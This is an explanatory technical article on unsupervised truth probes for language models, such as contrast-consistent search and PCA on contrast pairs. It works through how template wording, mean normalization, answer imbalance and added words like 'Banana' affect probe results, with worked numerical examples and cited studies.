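# How contrast-pair construction and normalization shape unsupervised probe results

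## How a truth probe is trained without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's input text is true. Classifiers usually learn from examples that people have labelled, but an unsupervised truth probe is trained without labels. Its builder takes a question with two possible answers, writes out both, runs each text through the model and looks for a pattern in the activations that separates one answer from the other. The method assumes that exactly one of the two answers is true.

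Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model that learns to imitate human writing also learns human errors, and that a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may learn errors the raters cannot detect. On questions beyond human ability, nobody can supply reliable labels. A probe that found truth inside the model without labels would avoid these problems. However, the search finds whatever most strongly separates the two texts in each contrast pair, and the experimenter's wording and data preparation strongly affect what that is.

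### From text to a probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer in turn computes a new vector for every token, often a few thousand numbers long. This vector is called an activation. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, which is one reason most experimenters use it.

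A linear probe turns an activation φ(x) into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a vector of the same length as the activation, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product θ · φ(x) measures how far the activation extends in the direction θ, so training a linear probe mostly means choosing a direction. When labels are available, training adjusts θ until p(x) is near 1 for true texts and near 0 for false ones. An unsupervised probe needs a different criterion for choosing θ.

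### One contrast pair and the choices behind it

A contrast pair consists of two copies of a yes-or-no question, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". For the question "Are cats mammals?", x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x- is "Are cats mammals? No". The experimenter knows that each pair in the dataset contains one true text and one false text, but not which is which.

Building a contrast pair involves several choices. One is the template, the fixed wording around the question. Burns and colleagues used about nine templates per dataset, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) starts from the statement "Cats are mammals" instead of a question. Another choice is the label words, which could be "True" and "False", "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2". The builder can also leave out the answer and negate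 the sentence, which gives "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, treat both constructions as contrast pairs.

The next step is to read the model's activations at a chosen layer and token. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used whichever layer gave the best result on an unmodified set of arithmetic problems, a choice that requires labels. The token matters too. The last token is the label word if the text stops there, and a full stop if the template adds one.

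Finally, the experimenter has to normalize the activations. Every x+ ends in "Yes" and every x- ends in "No", so the most obvious difference between the two groups is the label word. The standard remedy is to subtract each group's average activation from every activation in that group. Some experimenters also rescale the result. Below, φ(x) means the normalized activation.

### The CCS loss

Burns and colleagues called their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It chooses θ and b by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe's outputs violate two requirements. The probabilities of the two texts in a pair should sum to one, and they should not both sit in the undecided middle. For each pair the loss adds two terms:

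consistency = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x-))]²

confidence = min{p(x+), p(x-)}²

The full loss is the average of this sum over all pairs. A few values show what each term does.

| p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies the consistency term perfectly without learning anything, so the confidence term penalizes it. A probe that outputs nearly 0 for every input has almost no confidence loss but a high consistency loss. Neither term defines truth, though. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions has a corresponding probe with optimal loss.

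Training starts from a random θ and lowers the loss by gradient descent. Different starting points can lead to different final values of θ, so Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could do without labels. Farquhar and colleagues instead reported results from all 50 of their random starts, which is a stricter test of reliability.

To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two outputs:

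p(q) = ½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x-))]

For the first row of the table this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

### Simpler methods, a ceiling and a floor

A simpler method than CCS is to subtract the two activations of each pair, φ(x+) - φ(x-), and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Pairs whose difference falls on one side of zero along that direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. Burns and colleagues called this CRC-TPC. Subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, and leave what differs, which ought to be truth.

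Farquhar and colleagues also ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the same differences, using two clusters to represent the two answers. Burns and colleagues had another variant, a bimodal search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups far apart, regardless of overall scale. They added it because variance depends on scale, and a network can stretch one direction of its activations without changing its behaviour if later layers shrink it back.

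To see how much these methods miss, experimenters train a logistic regression probe on the same activations with the correct answers supplied. Its accuracy is called the supervised ceiling. Burns and colleagues measured it on held-out questions, while Farquhar and colleagues measured it on the training data, which gives a higher ceiling. For the lower baseline, experimenters use a probe with a random, untrained θ.

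### Which side is "true"?

None of the unsupervised methods determines which of its two groups holds the true answers. If PCA returns a direction w, then −w has the same variance and gives the opposite answer to every question. K-means returns two unlabeled clusters. In CCS, replacing every p with 1 − p leaves the consistency term unchanged. The original confidence term changes slightly, because it measures only how close the outputs come to 0. Farquhar and colleagues removed this asymmetry by taking the minimum over p(x+), p(x-), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x-), so that swapping p for 1 − p leaves the whole loss unchanged.

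Researchers usually use labels to decide which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same, and Canavan and colleagues pick the orientation with the higher AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks true items above false ones. So a reported accuracy of 80 percent means the probe sorted 80 percent of the questions correctly after someone chose which side meant "true".

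Scoring a probe by the better of its two possible labellings takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it raises the baseline. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured random probes under this rule and found an average accuracy of 75 percent on some easy datasets. Luck on individual questions cannot explain that result, because coin-toss answers to 400 test questions would average only about 52 percent under the same rule. Random directions do better because they can be correlated with truth, some positively and some negatively. If half of them score 75 percent and half score 25 percent, their plain average is 50 percent, but it rises to 75 percent when each is scored with its better labelling.

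A CCS co-author replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Both points seem fair, but neither justifies using 50 percent as the baseline.

Burns and colleagues sketched a way to use logic instead of labels to work out which of the probe's two groups is true and which is false. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are fish" in different groups, one of the sentences is false, so the sentence that joins them with "and" is also false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This only works if the model also represents the truth of compound sentences. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in a similar way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised, but picking the better labelling has remained common.

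### The 2022 comparison

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic, entailment, story completion and question answering. They balanced the correct answers, sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and held back 40 percent for testing. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and templates. Calibrated zero-shot uses the model's own output, with the threshold shifted so that each answer comes up half the time.

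| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA on differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

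The mean covers five models. T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets, so Burns and colleagues left it out.

A probe trained without labels beat the model's own answers by four points (top two rows), which was striking at the time. These figures come from old models, and CCS is no longer the leading unsupervised method. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a newer method that searches for a mutually consistent set of labels scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63 percent for CCS at its best layer.

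Further down the table, CCS and PCA on differences are 1.1 points apart on average, and both are more than 12 points below the ceiling.

### Why the pairs matter more than the loss

Emmons concluded from those numbers in 2023 that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the CCS loss adds little. Any standard unsupervised method achieves most of that accuracy once it has the pairs. In the table, PCA on differences reaches 98 percent of CCS's mean accuracy. The remaining gap may not come from consistency either, since CCS also fits the offset b while PCA sets its threshold at zero. T0 is the exception, with PCA trailing CCS by 12 points. The mean excludes T0, and including it would widen the gap between the two methods from 1.1 points to about 2.9.

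Other evidence mostly favours Emmons. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Roger found that CCS probes sometimes had a loss on test questions above 0.20, the loss from always answering 0.4, while their accuracy stayed high. Those probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, but the averaged prediction was still usually right. The consistency requirement is unlikely to explain their accuracy, since they often failed it.

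There is also a mathematical reason for the similarity, which EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, set out in full. Pick any direction w. Let X be the score of x+ along it, w · φ(x+), and let Y be the score of x-. PCA on differences chooses the w of length one for which Var(X − Y) is largest. Subtracting the group averages has made the means of X and Y zero, so the variance is just the average square, and expanding the square gives

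Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] = (E[X²] + E[Y²]) − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The bracket is large when scores lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last part is large and positive when X and Y have opposite signs, so that a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No", which is a form of consistency. PCA on differences therefore contains rough versions of both CCS terms, although nobody put them there.

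As an example, suppose that four yes-or-no questions have the correct answers yes, no, yes and no, and that the model's activations vary along four directions.

| What the direction encodes | X for the four questions | Y for the four questions | Confidence part | Consistency part | Var(X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the text | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Subject of the question | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
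| Unrelated noise | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whether the label word repeats an earlier word | 2, 2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The subject of the question has the largest scores, but contrast pairs remove it completely because both texts share it. They don't remove repetition, shown in the bottom row. If the word "Yes" already occurs in the first two questions and "No" in the other two, repetition flips within each pair just as truth does, but with twice the amplitude. PCA therefore picks repetition, and the resulting probe gets two of the four questions right. Noise can also mislead PCA. If it were twice as large, its variance would be 8, which is greater than that of truth, even though noise follows no consistent pattern.

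CCS has the same weakness, and Schouten and Bloem traced it to the confidence term. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. On Amazon product reviews, the full loss gave 93 percent accuracy, the confidence term alone 94 and the consistency term alone 67. On IMDb film reviews the figures were 87, 81 and 60. Accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed low even when they ruled out the answer 0.5 in two other ways, by forcing θ to have length one and by removing the directions in which the data do not vary, so the confidence term does more than rule out that answer. They argue that for a θ of fixed length, extreme probabilities require large scores, and large scores lie along directions of high variance. The confidence term thus pulls CCS towards the same directions that PCA finds.

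EleutherAI's own experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The team weighted each part of the formula separately and tested the probes on models fine-tuned to make errors on cue. The variance part mattered, while the consistency part made the probes worse on average across layers, but all the effects were small.

Switching between CCS, PCA and k-means offers little protection against a badly built contrast pair. All three start from the same two sets of activations and favour a feature that varies strongly, differs between the two texts, and is higher for the first text on some questions and for the second on others. Truth fits that description in a well-made pair. The template, label words, layer, token and normalization determine which other features fit it, and how strongly.

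## Subtracting the average of each answer group, and datasets where most answers are "yes"

Subtracting each group's average activation removes most of the difference caused by the label word, but it works as intended only when about half of the questions have the answer "Yes". When most do, the subtraction also removes part of the truth signal.

### CCS on raw activations

Suppose activations vary along just two axes. The first encodes the label word, at +5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No". The second encodes truth, at +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If the answer to a question is yes, x+ is at (5, 1) and x- is at (−5, −1). If the answer is no, x+ is at (5, −1) and x- is at (−5, 1).

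The next table gives the CCS loss on these raw activations for two probes, one along the label-word axis and one along the truth axis. Both have a θ of length one and no offset.

| Direction of θ | Correct answer | p(x+) | p(x-) | CCS loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label word | Yes | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Label word | No | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Truth | Yes | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.07 | Yes |
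| Truth | No | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 | No |

The label-word probe meets both requirements of the loss because its two probabilities sum to one and are confident. A longer θ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But the probe answers "Yes" to every question, so its accuracy is 50 percent on a balanced dataset and 90 percent on one where nine answers in ten are "Yes". The 90 percent could easily be mistaken for evidence of knowledge.

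The truth direction can also bring the loss close to zero, but it needs a θ five times as long to match the label word. Training makes such a long θ less likely, because Burns and colleagues start each run from a θ of length one and their optimizer applies weight decay, which mildly penalizes long θ, as Roger points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. So CCS on raw activations like these would most likely find the label word.

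### Mean normalization

Write r(x) for the raw activation of a text, before any normalization. For n questions, the two group averages are

μ+ = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ+)

μ- = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ-)

and mean normalization subtracts each average from its own group:

φ(xᵢ+) = r(xᵢ+) − μ+

φ(xᵢ-) = r(xᵢ-) − μ-

In the two-axis example with balanced answers, μ+ is (5, 0) and μ- is (−5, 0). After the subtraction, every activation is 0 on the label-word axis, while the values on the truth axis stay at +1 and −1. A probe along the label-word axis now gives every text the same probability, so its lowest possible loss is 0.20, which it reaches by always outputting 0.4. A probe along the truth axis has a lower loss of 0.07.

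The subtraction removes only the average effect of the label word. If "Yes" shifts the activation further in some questions than in others, the variation around the average remains, and that remainder can look very much like truth. Take two templates with equal numbers of questions. The label words lie at ±5 in the first template and at ±3 in the second. If the experimenter pools the templates, the averages are +4 and −4, which leaves these values on the label-word axis:

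| Template | x+ before | x- before | x+ after | x- after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The leftover is as large as the truth signal, and it has opposite signs within each pair. A probe that follows the leftover outputs "Yes" for every question in the first template and "No" for every question in the second, and has exactly the same loss as one that follows the truth signal.

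To avoid this, Burns and colleagues compute separate averages for each template, even though they train one probe on all of a dataset's templates together. They also normalize each dataset separately when they train on one and test on another. These precautions cover only differences the experimenter knows about. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, extend the idea to unknown differences by normalizing within clusters of similar pairs.

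### Rescaling

Many experimenters also rescale the activations. Burns and colleagues divide each group by a single number based on the average length of its activation vectors, and describe this step as less essential than subtracting the means.

If every activation becomes ten times smaller, a θ ten times longer in principle gives the same probabilities. But weight decay penalizes a longer θ, so small activations tend to leave the probe's probabilities close to 0.5. This probably explains why two sources disagree about how much rescaling matters. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, left it out because they held that it does not affect CCS. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the original code, says that it matters a lot with even slight regularization, meaning any penalty on long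 θ.

Unlike subtracting the average, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation makes all coordinates equally variable, so it can turn a weak feature into a strong one and change which direction PCA returns. According to the list of bugs, the original code rescales whole vectors, not single coordinates. The probes in two papers that both report "normalized" activations may therefore have received quite different data.

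### Why PCA needs the subtraction less

For PCA on differences, mean normalization does almost nothing. Let dᵢ = r(xᵢ+) − r(xᵢ-) be the raw difference for question i. The normalized difference is

φ(xᵢ+) − φ(xᵢ-) = dᵢ − (μ+ − μ-)

and μ+ − μ- is just the average of all the dᵢ. So normalizing the two groups amounts to centring the differences. PCA does that anyway, because variance measures spread around the average. EleutherAI's formula for the top direction leads to the same conclusion, since it contains only covariances and no means.

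In the two-axis example, every raw difference has the value 10 on the label-word axis. A constant has no variance, so PCA ignores that axis and returns the same direction with or without mean normalization.

Subtracting the group averages does change the position of zero, which PCA on differences uses as its threshold. With raw differences, the direction has to be almost exactly perpendicular to the label-word axis. A tilt of about six degrees adds roughly 1 to every score (a tenth of 10), which is half the distance between a "no" question and the threshold. Centring the differences removes that risk, but it also forces the scores to average zero, which puts the threshold in the right place only if the answers are balanced.

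### When most answers are "yes"

Let p, without brackets, be the answer balance, the share of questions whose correct answer is the first label word, "Yes". Every contrast pair contains one true and one false text, so half of all the texts are true whatever p is. Of those true texts, a share p end in "Yes".

On the truth axis, the raw difference between x+ and x- is 1 − (−1) = 2 for a "yes" question and −2 for a "no" question. The average difference is therefore

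2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Subtracting it gives

"yes" questions: 2 − (4p − 2) = 4(1 − p)

"no" questions: −2 − (4p − 2) = −4p

The average of the new differences is zero, so their variance is the average square:

p × 16(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 16p² = 16p(1 − p)

Real activations are noisier than this, so suppose each difference also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe points exactly along the truth axis and predicts "Yes" whenever the difference is above zero.

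| Answer balance p | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | Variance due to truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 50% |

At p = 0.9, the "yes" questions lie only 0.4 above the threshold, so noise pushes about a third of them below it. The probe still classifies almost every "no" question correctly. Its overall accuracy is 69 percent even though its direction is exactly right, compared with 90 percent for always answering "Yes".

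At p = 1, every x+ is true and every x- is false, so μ+ and μ- contain the entire average difference between true and false texts, and subtracting them removes it. A linear probe trained on these data would fail even with labels. Roger deliberately produced much the same situation by removing the direction that joins the average false text to the average true text, and the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 percent.

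The dataset is also part of the problem. When every answer is "Yes", the label word and truth coincide on every pair, and the unlabelled pairs contain no information that distinguishes them. Skipping the normalization would keep the truth signal, but it would also keep the label-word signal, which is five times stronger in this example.

### A misplaced threshold and a weaker direction

Imbalance does two kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies.

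One is a misplaced threshold. The "yes" and "no" questions are 4 apart at every balance below 1, but the point halfway between them moves from 0 at p = 0.5 to −1.6 at p = 0.9. AUROC reveals this because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions, not on any threshold. In the example, it stays at about 0.998 while accuracy falls from 98 to 69 percent.

CCS's adjustable offset b does not protect it from this problem. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is greater than p(x-), and b cannot change which is larger because it adds the same amount to both scores. CCS therefore compares the two texts just as PCA does, with the threshold at a difference of zero. This also means b can explain CCS's small lead over PCA only if it leads training to a different θ.

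The imbalance also harms the earlier step of finding a direction. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance due to truth, 16p(1 − p), falls from 4 to 1.44. Suppose an unrelated feature has a variance of 2 in the differences. In a balanced dataset, truth has twice that variance, so PCA finds the truth direction. Once p passes about 0.85, the variance due to truth drops below 2, and PCA returns the unrelated feature instead.

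CCS has a similar problem. With a θ of length one along the truth axis, its average loss is 0.07 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at p = 0.9. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, so at p = 0.9 the truth direction is barely better. The loss rises because nine pairs in ten now have scores close to the middle, which increases the confidence term. The consistency term doesn't contribute to the rise, because the scores of x+ and x- remain exactly opposite.

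A longer θ would lower that loss again, but other directions may lower it with a shorter θ. Schouten and Bloem measured how closely CCS probes on IMDb film reviews align with the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the single most variable direction (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), while those trained on the consistency term alone had almost no component in the top few directions. When imbalance reduces the variance along the truth direction, the confidence term pulls the probe towards other directions.

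A wrong direction lowers AUROC as well as accuracy. If the probe points 60 degrees away from truth and the noise is equal in all directions, the gap between "yes" and "no" questions shrinks from 4 to 2 and AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.92, which changing the threshold cannot fix. A fall in accuracy alone therefore suggests a misplaced threshold, while a fall in both suggests a worse direction.

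### What happened on real datasets

Angsten and Hays found the problem while trying to replicate the original CCS results. Burns and colleagues had balanced the answers in every dataset, so their results didn't cover unbalanced answers. Angsten and Hays first made the argument with small drawings of contrast pairs. In one drawing, a third of the answers are "Yes". Subtracting each group's average flips one pair, so that its false text scores higher than its true text, and accuracy drops to 66.7 percent even if CCS finds the right direction.

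They then tested on real data, using some of the models and datasets from the original paper. They created an imbalance by undersampling, discarding questions with one of the two answers until the rest had the desired ratio. Then they ran CCS and measured accuracy and AUROC.

On IMDb, where the task is to classify film reviews as negative or positive, both measures fell as the imbalance grew, and the drop became considerable at a ratio of 20 to 80. On RTE, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was gentler and became considerable at 10 to 90. CCS held up surprisingly well on some datasets, but Angsten and Hays judged the effect large enough to seriously hamper the method in practice.

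These results fit the calculation reasonably well. In the two-axis example, accuracy has already dropped by 15 points at a 20 to 80 split, which is where performance on IMDb began to decline. The fall in AUROC is more informative, because a misplaced threshold cannot cause it. On real data, imbalance apparently also leads CCS to a worse direction.

Undersampling also leaves the probe with less data to learn from, which could account for some of the decline. Reducing a balanced set of 600 questions to a ratio of 10 to 90 leaves about 333, only 33 of them with the rarer answer. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since Burns and colleagues found that CCS often does well with very few pairs. The decline on RTE is gentler, possibly because CCS tends to do badly on RTE even with balanced answers (Schouten and Bloem got 54 percent with Llama-2-7b), so its accuracy starts near chance and has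 little room to fall.

Canavan and colleagues later found that training only on correct solutions to maths problems hurt CCS and PCA, while training only on incorrect ones did not. This does not fit the calculation, which is symmetric and so implies that a dataset with only "no" answers should do as much damage as one with only "yes" answers.

### Balancing a dataset without labels

A balanced dataset would avoid both harms, but balancing requires labels. Someone has to know which questions have the answer "yes" to discard the surplus, and discarding questions at random would not fix the imbalance. Burns and colleagues could balance their datasets because they had all the correct answers. Their method therefore depended on labels to prepare the data, though not to train the probe.

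This is a problem for the intended uses of such probes. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each of many proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity. One hopes that nearly every answer is "No", and nobody could supply an equal number of plans known to be catastrophic.

Canavan and colleagues suggest using rough labels, such as the model's own answers, to resample the questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions have the answer "Yes", and the model gets 80 percent of each kind right. It labels 740 questions "Yes", 720 of them correctly, and 260 questions "No", only 80 of them correctly. Drawing equally from the two lists gives a dataset in which 83 percent of the answers are "Yes", down from 90 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would bring the share down to 66 percent, but then there is much less need for a probe. Canavan and colleagues add that rebalancing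 could also fail when the data contain a strong competing feature or questions without a clear answer.

Shuffling the answer options can sometimes balance a dataset without anyone knowing the correct answers. In the news-topic dataset that Burns and colleagues used, each question offers two topics in random order and the label words are "choice 1" and "choice 2", so the correct answer is "choice 1" about half the time.

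Rewriting a yes-or-no question in this form is riskier. If the options are "yes" and "no" in random order, "choice 1" is correct half the time, but the model may still encode which texts mean "yes". That feature now marks x+ in some pairs and x- in others, so subtracting the averages no longer removes it. If it is as strong as the label word was in the two-axis example, the probe will learn it and answer "yes" to everything.

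### Moving the threshold or borrowing the averages

Another approach is to correct the scores and leave the dataset unchanged. In the two-axis example at p = 0.9, moving the threshold from 0 to the midpoint at −1.6 restores accuracy to 98 percent. The experimenter can find that midpoint without labels because the scores form two visible groups. If the gap between the groups were 3 instead of 4, the small group of "no" questions would be a bulge in the tail of the large group rather than a separate peak.

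Someone who knows from another source what share of the answers are "Yes" could set the threshold so that the probe says "Yes" to that share of the questions. This requires one number instead of a label for every question. Assuming a share of one half would limit accuracy on an imbalanced dataset. If 90 percent of the answers are "Yes" and the probe says "Yes" to half of the questions, it can get at most 60 percent right. The calibrated zero-shot baseline has the same weakness, so imbalance would lower the accuracy of both methods in the 2022 comparison.

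Changing the threshold doesn't fix a probe that points in the wrong direction. To fix the direction, the experimenter has to change the training data or the averages. One option is to compute μ+ and μ- from other questions in the same template with known answers, so that the experimenter can balance them. In the two-axis example, this fully corrects the threshold, because the "yes" questions return to 2 and the "no" questions to −2, whatever the balance of the dataset of interest. The truth values of CCS's training texts also return to +1 and −1, so its loss along the truth axis is 0.07 again. PCA still centres the differences when finding a direction, so the borrowed averages correct only its threshold.

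The remedy works only if the label word has the same effect in both sets of questions. If "Yes" and "No" lie at ±5 in the easy reference questions and at ±7 in the hard ones, subtracting the reference averages leaves +2 on every x+ and −2 on every x-. This difference is larger than the truth signal, so CCS finds the label word again.

Erasing the label word with a different method doesn't solve the problem either. EleutherAI used LEACE, which applies one linear formula to all activations so that no linear probe can predict which answer a text ends in. In the two-axis example, LEACE gives exactly the same truth values as mean normalization, which are 4(1 − p) and −4p after taking differences. Any method that removes the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts also removes the part of the truth signal contained in that difference.

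### Scoring new questions

A trained probe needs normalized activations, so anyone applying it to a new question must choose which averages to subtract. Researchers have often used averages that include the test questions themselves. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* reports that the original code normalized each dataset before splitting it into training and test questions, and calls this bad practice. The effect is small for a random split of a large dataset, because both parts have nearly the same averages. It matters more in the transfer tests, where Burns and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews reached an average accuracy of 71.8 percent in these tests, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is good evidence that θ transfers between tasks. But each new dataset was balanced and normalized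 with its own averages, so the result does not show whether the threshold also transfers.

Canavan and colleagues instead keep the training set's averages. The next table compares the two practices in the two-axis example for a probe that already points along the truth axis.

| Training balance | Test balance | Accuracy with training averages | Accuracy with test averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
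| 0.5 | 0.9 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 69% | 69% |

Neither practice is always better. What counts is whether the questions behind the averages are balanced.

When the averages are computed on the test batch, the probe's answer to a question also depends on the other questions in the batch. Before noise, "Are cats mammals?" has a truth difference of 2 in a balanced batch but only 0.4 in a batch where 90 percent of the answers are "Yes", although the model's activations for the question are identical. In a batch of two questions, the normalized differences are exact opposites, so the probe must answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other even if both correct answers are "Yes".

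When the averages come from a single question, the probe cannot answer it. Each average equals the activation itself, so the subtraction leaves zero and the probe outputs 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS sometimes works when trained on a single contrast pair, but that is possible only if the averages came from more than that one question. To score questions one at a time, the experimenter has to store averages from an earlier set and use the same template for every new question.

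## Adding a word or an opinion to the template

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added the same word to both texts in contrast pairs and found that unsupervised probes often detected the added word instead of the right answer. The word should not have changed the probes' answers, because subtracting one text of a pair from the other should cancel everything the two have in common.

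### "Banana" and "Shed"

The standard template for IMDb film reviews starts with "Consider the following example:" and gives the review. It then ends with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and the label word, "positive" or "negative". The modified template adds a full stop and one more word after the label word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts of a pair get the same word, so one pair might end in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana".

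Because the assignment is random, the extra word carries no information about the review. The team could therefore tell what a probe had learned by scoring its answers separately against the sentiment and the added word. A perfect sentiment detector scores 100 percent on sentiment and about 50 percent on the word, and a perfect word detector does the reverse.

The experiments used Chinchilla, T5-11B (one of the models in the 2022 comparison) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions. Besides IMDb, the datasets were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia, where the task is to pick a text's topic from two options. The team ran every method with 50 random seeds. Every dataset had equal numbers of each answer, so imbalance cannot explain the results.

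On IMDb with Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well with the standard template. With either "Banana" or "Shed" added to each prompt, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, and PCA and k-means accurately sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS results varied by seed, even though the seeds differed only in the starting values of θ. Many scored 100 percent on the added word, while others missed it. Supervised probes could still find the sentiment, which also appeared as a weaker grouping in plots of the activations.

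The pattern was similar on BoolQ, except that accuracy was poor even with the standard template. T5-11B also showed a similar pattern on both datasets, at lower accuracy. Laurito and colleagues later replicated the IMDb result on Mistral-7B.

### Why the word does not cancel

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, recalls doubting that some of these results were possible. The doubt was reasonable. Suppose the added word shifts every activation by +2 if it is "Banana" and by −2 if it is "Shed", regardless of the label word. With the label words at ±5, as in the earlier two-axis example, the raw values are:

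| Added word | x+ | x- | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 7 | −3 | 10 |
| Shed | 3 | −7 | 10 |

The difference is 10 for every question. Mean normalization turns it into 0, so neither PCA on differences nor k-means can detect the word.

The consistency term in CCS rules out the same probe, even though CCS never subtracts x- from x+. After normalization, a probe whose θ is a unit vector along this direction gives both texts of a "Banana" pair a probability of 0.88 and both texts of a "Shed" pair 0.12. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to one, but they sum to 1.76 for "Banana" and 0.24 for "Shed", so the consistency term is 0.58. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for every question, so this probe could not sort the reviews even by their added word.

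All this assumes that the added word and the label word affect the activation independently. They may well not. Farquhar and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which now belongs to the added word, and "positive" or "negative" may leave a stronger trace there when the added word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed". Suppose the gap between the two label words is 13 with "Banana" and 7 with "Shed":

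| Added word | x+ | x- | Gap | Gap after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 6.5 | −6.5 | 13 | +3 |
| Shed | 3.5 | −3.5 | 7 | −3 |

The average gap is 10, so subtracting the group averages removes too little from the "Banana" pairs and too much from the "Shed" pairs. This leaves +3 or −3, depending only on the added word. Truth contributes +2 or −2 along its own axis. The leftover has a variance of 9 and truth has a variance of 4, so PCA returns the leftover's direction. The probe then gives one answer to every review that ends in "Banana" and the other to every review that ends in "Shed".

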